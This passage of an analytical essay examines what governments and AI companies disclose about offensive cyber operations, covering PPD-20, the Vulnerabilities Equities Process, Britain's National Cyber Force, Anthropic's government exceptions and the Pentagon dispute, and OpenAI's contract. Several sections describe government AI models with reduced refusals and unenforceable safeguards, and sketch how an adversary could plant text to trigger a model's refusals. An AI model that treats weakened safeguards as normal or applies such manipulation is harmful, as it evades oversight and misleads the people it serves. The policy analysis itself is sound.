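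The journalist Marc Ambinder, in The Week's *Secrecy as the enemy of the state*, called the directive absurdly overclassified. He quoted two paragraphs marked Top Secret, a label for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage". In his reading, they revealed only that a government already known to have cyber weapons might one day use them.

Ambinder left out one sentence that did reveal a limit. It said that an offensive operation might take considerable time and effort if the United States did not already have access to the target and the tools to attack it. An adversary could infer that the Americans would try to get access before a crisis, and that finding intruders in peacetime would leave the Americans with fewer options in war. A foreign government with its own hackers would have known this, but a less capable one might have found it useful.

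Foreign governments also learned from the rules that the United States would normally seek a country's consent before causing effects on computers there, but that the President could make exceptions. Allies might reasonably have wanted to know this, and so might adversaries who kept their servers in allied countries.

The most visible damage was diplomatic, though any operational harm might have stayed secret. The leak came hours before Obama met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, whom he planned to confront about Chinese hacking. Truthout's *Obama Orders List of Foreign Cyber Targets* reports that White House officials denied that the directive meant more attacks overseas but did not dispute the planning it called for. The directive's first page cites four legal grounds for secrecy: military plans, intelligence activities, scientific and technological matters, and the vulnerabilities or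 capabilities of systems. It does not cite the separate ground for foreign relations, so the drafters apparently did not classify the document to prevent diplomatic harm.

President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with another classified policy, NSPM-13. A White House official soon said publicly that the new framework had brought "operational success", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*. But Congress had to wait more than a year to read the policy, as MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy* reports.

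### Software flaws the government keeps

Intelligence agencies often get into computers through flaws that the software's maker does not know about. If an agency reports a flaw, the maker can fix it and everyone is safer, but the agency loses a way into those computers. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, a foreign service might find it too and use it against Americans. US agencies weigh these interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010.

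The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the policy in 2014 and obtained a redacted copy from the U.S. government (2015) in September 2015. One released paragraph had been marked Secret, although it contained little more than an instruction to agencies to classify flaws under their own rules. According to EFF, the government had blacked out every reference to the offensive use of flaws and argued that merely admitting such use would damage national security. In January 2016, after EFF asked the judge to rule in its favor, the government released a fuller version that restored many of those references.

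This was close to a claim that a category was secret even without any details. The government dropped the claim before the judge ruled on it, so the case set no precedent. But dropping it suggests that officials did not expect to persuade a judge that foreign governments were unaware that the NSA exploited software flaws.

In November 2017 the Trump administration published the full charter for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The charter gives priority to disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using a flaw. It describes how agencies make the decision and which of them take part. It doesn't name any flaws the government has kept, because a maker who knew about a flaw would fix it, which is a reason for secrecy that doesn't depend on mosaic theory.

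The charter also promised annual statistics on how many flaws the government kept as well as how many it disclosed, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*. Congress later wrote a weaker requirement into law. The text on congress.wiki requires a public appendix with the number of flaws disclosed and how many of those are known to have been fixed. The figures for flaws submitted for review, or excluded from it, go to the intelligence committees in a classified report, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

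Senator Ron Wyden released the first public figures about seven years after the charter. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the government had probably decided at first to withhold those ten. ODNI could not say how many of the 39 had been fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. No figures for a later year appear to be public.

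The 39 disclosed flaws are little evidence of whether the government favors disclosure unless the number it kept is also known. If agencies had reviewed 43 flaws, they disclosed about 91% of them, but if they had reviewed 390, they disclosed only 10%. The missing number would also interest a foreign intelligence service, since a sharp rise from one year to the next might suggest that the NSA was planning more operations. But like the intelligence budget total, the number would not show the service where to look, because it would not identify the programs that had the flaws. It also would not show how valuable the flaws were, since one in a common operating system may be worth more than fifty in obscure software.

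### Britain's National Cyber Force

Britain went further than either of these American documents by describing what its operations do. The National Cyber Force, created in 2020, combines people from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. In April 2023 the British government published the National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), which sorts the force's operations into three broad categories:

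- countering terrorists, criminals and states that use the internet to do harm across borders;
- countering threats to the security of data and computer systems;
- supporting British military operations and foreign policy.

These categories cover why the force acts and against whom. Other passages describe its methods, such as disrupting an adversary's communications at critical times, impairing or disabling equipment, and covertly contacting dangerous people to influence them. The paper also gives examples of past operations, including some against terrorist groups, sanctions evasion and online images of child abuse, but not their dates, places or targets. Britain therefore acknowledged carrying out such operations, but only in general terms.

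The force generally does not confirm individual operations because, according to the paper, doing so "undermines the benefits of ambiguity and risks enabling adversaries to develop better defences." The paper adds that most of the framework governing the force's operations must remain secret. Preserving ambiguity is an unusual reason for secrecy because it concerns an adversary's state of mind. The force sometimes wants its targets not to realize that a cyber operation is causing their problems, and it wants them to lose confidence in their data and equipment.

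A general description may help with the second of those aims. A criminal gang that has read the paper might start to suspect British interference whenever its servers fail, even if the cause is a faulty cable. On the other hand, the paper says that the force often gets better results by degrading a system over time than by shutting it down, because an adversary can quickly replace a system that has plainly failed. An adversary who reads this has reason to take small malfunctions seriously. That makes it more useful to an adversary than any of the three categories, yet the government evidently considered it safe enough to publish.

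The paper says that the size of the investment justified telling the public more, and that openness helps secure the force's "licence to operate". Sir Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, hoped the paper would give like-minded governments a basis for a shared approach, according to Army Technology's *UK provides transparency on cyber operations*.

### Deterrence, allies and retaliation

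Advocates of openness often say that it deters attacks. Ambinder argued in 2013 that an enemy must know both that the United States has cyber weapons and that it has planned to use them. In August 2026, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding made a similar case in CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, urging American officials to talk publicly about their intention to hunt and disrupt hackers.

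There is little evidence for this. The British paper says only that it may contribute to deterrence, and acknowledges limited evidence for cyber operations as a main deterrent. Riam Kim-Mcleod, in RUSI's *Licence to Operate*, gives one example from crime. After ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, a Russian-language criminal forum banned discussion of ransomware for fear of law enforcement. But the forum's members were probably reacting to the political uproar over the attack rather than to a published policy.

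Kim-Mcleod's argument that disclosure builds legitimacy and reassures allies seems stronger. She argues that regular communication builds trust with other governments, companies and the public, and helps counter Russian and Chinese accounts of who attacked whom. People cannot give informed support to operations they have never heard of. Allies also have a practical interest in knowing the rules, as PPD-20's provisions on consent show. A short list of categories would tell them some of what they want to know, but an ally worried about its own networks would also want to know the exceptions.

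The main objection to publicly acknowledging offensive operations is that other countries may copy them or retaliate. PPD-20 directed officials to consider the risk of retaliation and "the establishment of unwelcome norms of international behavior", but as risks of carrying out an operation, not of publishing a policy. A country has a much better reason to retaliate if an American attack destroys one of its power stations than if the United States publishes a policy.

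Officials who spoke to Ambinder objected to publication itself, saying that a public doctrine would put the United States at a disadvantage in negotiating cyber treaties and that adversaries would use it against the country in public argument. Ambinder replied to the treaty objection that Chinese generals had already acknowledged their own cyber capabilities. He gave the other objection a little weight because Hong Kong had cited Snowden's revelations as a reason not to hand him over, but he noted that those revelations named specific targets and the directive did not.

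Imitation is harder to assess. China and Russia were hacking foreign networks long before Britain published its paper, so they needed little encouragement. A smaller country might cite the British example to justify its own program, and Fleming wanted friendly governments to follow it. Kim-Mcleod also reports a concern that openness could commit governments to red lines. That concern applies mainly to published limits, since a government that lists what it may do has not promised to do it.

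Retaliation is more plausible when a publication identifies people. Shah and Harding report that American companies worry about violence against their staff if they help the government attack drug cartels online. That danger comes from cartels learning which companies took part, so a list of operations without the companies' names would not add to it.

### What the United States said in 2026

The US government has since become much more open. Its March 2026 cyber strategy promises to "deploy the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations", according to Politico's *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026). Johnson's *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries* reports that the strategy also praises American "cyber operators and tools" used in operations against Iran and Venezuela.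 The strategy thus confirms that the US has used cyber capabilities against both countries.

The Trump administration's cyber strategy says little about the rules for offensive operations. Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) calls it a high-level statement of intent. The counterterrorism strategy that followed in May threatened offensive cyber operations against those "planning to kill Americans" and their supporters, but Nextgov's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026) notes that it did not describe the operations.

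The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum signed on 12 August, was more specific. It creates a program in which private companies may help the government attack foreign criminal groups, and it defines two kinds of permitted operation. "Cyber effects operations" manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data, and "cyber surveillance operations" secretly collect information from them.

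The 2026 definition of cyber surveillance closely follows PPD-20's 2012 definition of "cyber collection". Both describe gaining access without authorization, or beyond what the owner has authorized, mainly to collect intelligence, including information that could help with later operations, and with the intention of remaining undetected. The 2012 definition was Confidential and was meant to stay classified until October 2037, while the White House published the 2026 definition on its website.

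The administration in 2026 had had years to see how adversaries responded to the leaked definition, and it chose to publish very similar wording. That choice doesn't prove that the earlier definition was harmless when Obama signed it, because the leak had long since made it public and the new program concerns criminals, not foreign armies.

The memorandum also publishes limits. The program's directors may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. They may target only groups that a foreign government does not run. The memorandum presumes that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise, apparently to prevent gangs from exploiting the second limit by claiming official protection. A classified annex governs the details of how officials will choose targets and coordinate operations. In *Presidential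 Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), Mayer Brown expects more nonpublic procedures on how the operations will respect other countries' sovereignty.

The administration has been more guarded about AI. The March strategy calls for faster adoption of AI for network defense, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026). The August memorandum mentions only "automation", to streamline the program. The 2023 British paper doesn't mention AI. But Congress told the Pentagon in 2022 to plan how it would adopt AI for cyber operations, so foreign governments have known for years that the military was interested.

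The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the President issued on 2 June 2026, shows what the administration prefers to hide. It requires a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers may voluntarily give the government early access to them. The order is mostly about defending American systems, but its stated aim of cultivating "advanced AI-enabled capabilities" is broad enough to include attack.

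Together, the order and the August memorandum disclose permissions but not capabilities. The government told criminals what kinds of operation it might carry out against them, but it keeps secret its own measurements of how well AI models can hack. That secrecy is less protective because AI companies publish their own cyber test results. If a company listed offensive cyber assistance among its permissions for government customers, foreign readers would learn that its model is allowed to help with a kind of work the government already describes in public. Anthropic might list such a permission if it goes ahead with its reported plan to permit cyber operations.

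## Anthropic's published exceptions for government customers

By January 2026, Anthropic was letting the Pentagon use its models for offensive cyber operations. It does not seem to have added this to its public list of exceptions for governments, which had named only one kind of use since 2024. The permission became public through a lawsuit.

### A list with one entry

Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy. In 2024 the policy forbade, among other things, tracking a person's location or communications without consent, which would rule out much intelligence work. That June, Anthropic announced that two of its models were available to American intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service. It had also written exceptions to the policy for "carefully selected government agencies".

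The exceptions covered one category, legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic gave three examples: combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to respond. It said all its other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

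Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June that year, does not itself name any category. A general clause lets the company "tailor use restrictions" for a government customer if it judges the contract terms and safeguards adequate. The same sentence was in the policy in November 2026.

Anthropic named the category on a separate help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*. In December 2025 the page still listed only foreign intelligence analysis, as an example of what the company may allow, and omitted the three illustrations. Anthropic had added domestic surveillance to the restrictions it said remained. It also said it chose agencies by considering factors such as their legal authority and how much independent and democratic oversight they were under.

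The Pentagon's actual terms went much further. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in January 2026 they permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection", but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

| Date | Document | Permitted uses it names | Restrictions it names |
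|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Announcement | Foreign intelligence analysis | Disinformation, weapons, censorship, malicious cyber operations |
| December 2025 | Help page | Foreign intelligence analysis | The same, plus domestic surveillance |
| January 2026 | Pentagon's terms | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations, certain intelligence collection | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare |
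| November 2026 | Usage policy | None, only the general clause | None specific to governments |

The help page is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic may not regard a lawful military operation as "malicious", or the terms may have changed between the two dates. The company also said that its exceptions policy applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in its system for matching safeguards to a model's dangers, so the page may not have covered the models the Pentagon was using. Ordinary readers had no way to tell, and anyone who relied on the page would have thought that the Pentagon could not use Claude to attack computer networks. A voter or a legislator was more likely to make that mistake than a foreign intelligence service, which has spies and other sources.

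### Claude Gov

On 5 June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security customers. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It also said they were better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, using languages and dialects important to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis. The Washington Times (2025) reported the claim about fewer refusals the next day. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited a source who said the models could run in top secret environments.

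A foreign intelligence service would have learned very little from the statement about refusals. An intelligence agency has little use for a model that refuses to work with classified documents, so any supplier would have to fix that. Foreign analysts could also test the public version of Claude on some of the many leaked classified documents.

The other three improvements were in capabilities, and Anthropic advertised them even though officials usually want to hide capabilities more than permissions. The descriptions were too vague to help an adversary much. A list of the improved dialects might have shown where American agencies were short of linguists, but Anthropic did not name any.

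The public learned that Claude Gov refused less than the commercial version, but not how much less. The California court later gave a fuller account. Anthropic protects the commercial version through training, automated safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the automated safeguard records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot block anything. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy there and does not directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. These facts matter more to public debate than the phrase "refuse less" because they show that the two remaining bans depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

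Anthropic has also relaxed Claude's behavior for a civilian agency. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The help page's only entry covered foreign intelligence, and nothing on the page suggested such an arrangement.

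### Permission for cyber operations

In October 2025 Axios' *Scoop*, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations "with a human in the loop". The source said these customers had previously used Claude only for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats. Anthropic reportedly also planned to let the models go beyond analyzing foreign intelligence to making recommendations about it, and to let them produce war games and military training materials. Agencies would be able to test possible future uses in isolated environments.

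This was the most revealing disclosure because it described a change and roughly dated it. By combining it with the court's later account, a foreign analyst could conclude that Anthropic probably added the permission between October 2025 and January 2026.

The analyst could then look for an operation that fitted those dates. In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that they had used Claude in the raid. In its March cyber strategy, the administration praised cyber tools used against Venezuela. AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access* summarised a statement in which Anthropic said that agencies were using Claude for cyber operations. Combining these sources, the analyst might suspect that Claude had helped to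 hack Venezuelan networks.

That is a real example of how a mosaic could form, but the conclusion could easily be wrong, since Claude might only have summarized intelligence reports for the raid. The inference also depends mostly on the report that the military used Claude there, an operational fact that no category list would include. Even a correct guess would have been of limited use to Venezuelan officials, because they would need to fix the same security flaws whether a person or a model had found them.

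The public had more to gain from the Axios report. Anthropic's own page ruled out malicious cyber operations, and the report was evidence that the company meant to let the military conduct cyber operations of some kind. But the report relied on a single anonymous source and Anthropic did not respond to Axios, so readers could not be sure of this until the court documents appeared.

The supplier's name may have been the most useful fact for a foreign intelligence service, because it identified which company's computers to break into and which public product to study for weaknesses that the government's version might share. Anthropic's sales announcements revealed that it was a supplier. In July 2025, for example, Anthropic said that Claude was part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir, a defense software company. A government could publish a category list without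 naming its suppliers.

### The 2026 dispute and the lawsuits

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

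The two sides negotiated by email while arguing in public. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree, and Amodei publicly refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage government systems.

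Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth made the designations under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. Vincent's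 *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the Pentagon, which had been replacing Claude, had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September.

### What the government objected to

The government complained about the publicity, but apparently not because it feared adversaries could learn anything from the disputed terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei and wrote the memorandum justifying the California designation, accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations and of behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

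The government's lawyer, James Harlow, repeated the complaint at a July hearing, which Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Harlow listed Anthropic's disclosure of the negotiations among the reasons the Pentagon had lost trust in the company. He also said that Michael had questions about how classified details were being protected. In Parloff's account, Harlow did not say that the terms themselves were classified or that revealing them had helped anyone.

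Harlow wanted to keep other facts secret. An Anthropic executive had allegedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and Harlow would not say in open court exactly what the executive had asked, because it concerned active operations. He also objected when Lin asked whether any agencies had expanded their use of Claude, partly because the answer would reveal confidential information about national security tools. He was protecting information about operations and actual use, while his clients had argued publicly about permissions and limits for months. In January, Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include the "any lawful use" clause, and he repeated the demand on social media.

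The courts were more open about actual use. In April, the appeals court in Washington wrote that the Pentagon had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

The government did not make a mosaic argument, which is moderately good evidence that officials did not think the terms were dangerous to reveal. They were looking for reasons to distrust Anthropic, and accusing it of having helped adversaries would have given them a strong one. But they would have found it awkward to claim that the terms were secret while Hegseth was denouncing them online.

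### What a published ban tells an adversary

Adversaries might still learn from published limits what American AI will not do. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is the more worrying of the two. An enemy who knew that a person had to approve every strike might send more drones than people could assess in time, or jam the link between a weapon and its operator.

But planning around Anthropic's ban would be rash. It applied to only one company's models, the company could not enforce it, and the Pentagon was publicly demanding its removal. The ban revealed the most in February 2026, when, according to Axios, Claude was the only such model available on the military's classified systems. It revealed much less by September, when most of the classified work was on other companies' models. The surveillance ban would help foreign spies even less, because it protected only Americans.

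Anthropic said in March that both bans concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The company's reasons for the bans could be more sensitive, because an enemy who learned exactly how the model tended to fail could try to make it fail. In February Amodei said that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably, which was too general to exploit.

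An enemy would also gain more from knowing about a refusal trained into the model than from knowing about a contractual ban. If a government's model still refused to discuss biological weapons, an enemy who knew this might add a few sentences about anthrax to ordinary messages, hoping that the model would refuse to translate them. A public list that named only contract terms would not reveal weaknesses of this kind.

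### Who could stop a company from publishing

Officials would have trouble classifying Anthropic's general usage policy or its 2024 announcement, because the government does not own or control them and Anthropic did not write them for the government. But the Pentagon helped write the terms it negotiated with Anthropic, since Michael and Amodei exchanged drafts by email, and an official could probably classify those terms if disclosing them would damage national security. Anthropic might then be free to say that it permits offensive cyber operations for some governments, but not that the Pentagon had agreed to particular terms. If only one customer has the permission, however, even the general statement describes a single contract.

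A contract can also require secrecy about unclassified terms, in which case the company would need its customer's consent to publish them. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon through other contractors, whose own agreements might add further restrictions. It also spent 18 months being vetted for a Top Secret facility clearance, and a company with that clearance has good reason to ask before publishing anything that might be restricted.

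The government can also buy from another company, as Lin acknowledged. She held that Anthropic's public arguments about the limits on government AI were protected speech, even though they concerned a contract negotiation. That ruling would help a company that published its terms against the government's wishes, but it would probably not excuse one that had promised to keep them secret. The appeals court in Washington, however, found nothing unconstitutional in the other designation, so companies cannot be sure how far the government may go in punishing them. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it could cost billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Losses on that scale may deter a company from publishing a list, even an unclassified one.

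## The Pentagon's contract with OpenAI and the phrase "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI took over much of the classified work that Anthropic lost. In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* revealed that the Pentagon had sought OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase came from a contract document the Pentagon had released under FOIA. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the signed contract does not contain the phrase.

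### What the lawsuit produced

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, helped The Intercept sue for the Pentagon's AI contracts. The reporter, Sam Biddle, had earlier sued over Project Maven. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's AI office had publicly announced all four deals, each worth up to $200 million, in July 2025 (CDAO, 2025).

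The four contracts share much of their wording. In each, the company and the military agree to refine AI models for "areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". The companies promise briefings on how well their models perform and forecasts of the risks later models might pose. In return, they may receive test data and briefings on military operations and threats.

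The disputed phrase appears in an updated version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, in a section on what the company must deliver. One item requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The contract defines a mission model as one that OpenAI has built for national security work and that has "minimal refusal rates". It does not describe the problem sets or the requests that the models should stop refusing.

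Without those details the phrase is ambiguous. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, so it depends on what people ask. Suppose testers give two models the same 1,000 requests, of which 950 are legitimate intelligence work and 50 break OpenAI's rules. The first model refuses 10 of the legitimate requests and all 50 of the others, a rate of 6%. The second refuses nothing. "Minimal" could describe the first model, if it means as few refusals as the rules allow, or the second, if the Pentagon meant it literally. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but an agency tired of a model refusing to translate threatening messages might have used the same words.

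### Signed contract or draft?

The Intercept had good reasons to think the document was final. It had requested only executed contracts and excluded drafts, and nothing the Pentagon released was marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to version P00003 that day. When The Intercept asked whether the text with the phrase was the final one, the Justice Department lawyer handling the case said it was the signed and executed version.

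Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the government would provide the "correct document" at a later date.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon. He said OpenAI rejected the language and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released records and the executed contract. He promised a full explanation of how the error happened, then stopped answering The Intercept's questions.

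The two denials differ slightly. Evans said OpenAI had "never agreed" to language requiring minimal refusal rates. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said only that the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would also be true if it had been in an earlier contract that was later replaced. OpenAI signed a further version on 27 February, so the difference could matter, though Bliss may have chosen "active" without much thought.

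OpenAI is probably right about the final text. Evans made a specific claim that the real contract could disprove, and he made it during a lawsuit to obtain that contract. The signature is also consistent with his account, because it is on a separate document and someone could have filed the wrong text with it. But the Pentagon could release the correct document with the passage blacked out, which lowers the risk that a false claim would be exposed. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles.

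No corrected contract appears to have become public by early December 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on the dispute.

Nobody denies that the Pentagon asked for such a model. Evans's explanation depends on that request, since OpenAI could not have rejected the language unless somebody had proposed it.

### What the Pentagon released and what it blacked out

| Released | Blacked out |
|---|---|
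| The areas of work in the original contracts: intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, autonomous systems | Descriptions of the deliverables added in later versions |
| The definition of "OpenAI Mission Models" in the disputed document | All the text under the same heading in the version of 27 February |
| A clause placing OpenAI engineers in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands | The whole "System Oversight" section of the same version |

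According to Biddle, the government blacked out the new deliverables on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. He does not say which FOIA exemption was used for each redaction or report a specific ground for withholding the oversight section. Corporate confidentiality normally falls under Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Military secrecy could fall under Exemption 1 or Exemption 3, which the Pentagon used in the Maven case.

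The government does not appear to have made a mosaic argument in this lawsuit. Its reported grounds are ordinary secrecy and commercial confidentiality, and neither depends on combining harmless facts. The government might still make a mosaic argument in a sworn declaration, since the Pentagon had not finished producing documents as of September.

The Pentagon's handling of the phrase suggests that officials didn't think it was dangerous. Someone had blacked out much of the contract but left "minimal refusal rates" readable. When The Intercept asked about the text before publishing, officials said it was the wrong version. In the replies The Intercept reported, they did not say that publishing it would help an adversary. But the readable phrase is weaker evidence than usual, because a reviewer who may have sent the wrong version may also have missed a sensitive phrase.

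The blacked-out oversight section is harder to assess. It might describe how OpenAI detects misuse, which an adversary who had broken into the system could use to avoid detection. Or it might list only who meets whom and how often. The Pentagon's first AI chief, Jack Shanahan, told DefenseScoop that he used to discuss the testing of military AI publicly, without revealing anything sensitive, because "I owe it to people to talk about this." FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. There may have been no sentence in the section that was safe to publish, but the Pentagon should have to explain why.

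### The terms OpenAI published

Months before the FOIA release, OpenAI had voluntarily published some of the contract's terms. On 28 February, the day after it signed the agreement for classified networks, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quoted two paragraphs of the contract and listed three "red lines". OpenAI said its technology could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

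The quoted contract is looser than OpenAI's list of red lines. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and it limits the ban on high-stakes decisions in a similar way. Someone who read only the red lines would think OpenAI had forbidden both uses outright.

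OpenAI also said that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. The published text supports this only in part. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but elsewhere refers simply to "applicable law".

After heavy criticism, OpenAI added two clauses on 2 March. One says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The other says the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with data bought from commercial brokers. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official said "intentional" was a loophole, since the military could collect Americans' data while looking for something else and call it unintended. On 3 March Axios reported that the two sides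 had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it.

These terms do not strictly contradict the disputed phrase. OpenAI said it would not provide "guardrails off" models and that it kept control of its safety stack, the software it runs around a model. That software includes classifiers that check whether anyone is crossing the red lines, so it could block the forbidden uses even if the model itself refused very little. But OpenAI also said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. That would rule out a model with minimal refusal rates if OpenAI regards ordinary refusals as key safeguards, but it did not say whether it does.

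The phrase "all lawful purposes" may also matter more than "minimal refusal rates". In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi writes that both sides cared so much about such wording because they believed an "all legal use" clause would legally bar a company from designing its safety stack to refuse requests that were legal and otherwise safe. If that reading is right, the clause OpenAI published would have much of the effect intended for the deleted phrase, and the Pentagon could have given up the phrase without losing much.

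### What an adversary could learn

Within about a day, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 had published the phrase, with a screenshot of the clause and both denials, in *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026).

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" would have told a foreign intelligence service very little. In June 2025, DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI was offering custom national security models on a limited basis. In a January 2026 speech quoted by LexBlog, Defense Secretary Hegseth said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Anthropic had already advertised a government model that refused less. An analyst who knew all this would have expected the Pentagon to ask OpenAI for fewer refusals, whatever secret programs it might have been running.

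The areas of work also reveal little. All four contracts list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems in the same words, so the list doesn't show what OpenAI in particular was doing.

An analyst could try to build a mosaic from these documents and public procurement records. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows that US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, made an agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training", worth up to $3.5 million. Poulson, a journalist who covers the agreement, notes that OpenAI had earlier recruited Paul Nakasone, a former head of the command. An analyst who combined these facts with the phrases "cybersecurity" and "minimal refusal rates" might infer that OpenAI was training a model to hack without refusing.

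Every link in that inference is weak. "AI platform training" may mean lessons for staff. Cyber Command defends networks as well as attacking them, and its agreement is separate from the contract with the disputed phrase. The procurement record is the most informative piece, because it names the customer. If the government is worried about this mosaic, it has more reason to hide that record than a list of permitted uses.

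Other disclosures would be more useful to an adversary. OpenAI said its models run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone. An enemy could infer that cutting a unit's connection would also cut it off from OpenAI's models. The clause on embedded engineers identifies a group that a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit or hack. OpenAI volunteered the first fact and the Pentagon released the second, and neither would appear on a category list.

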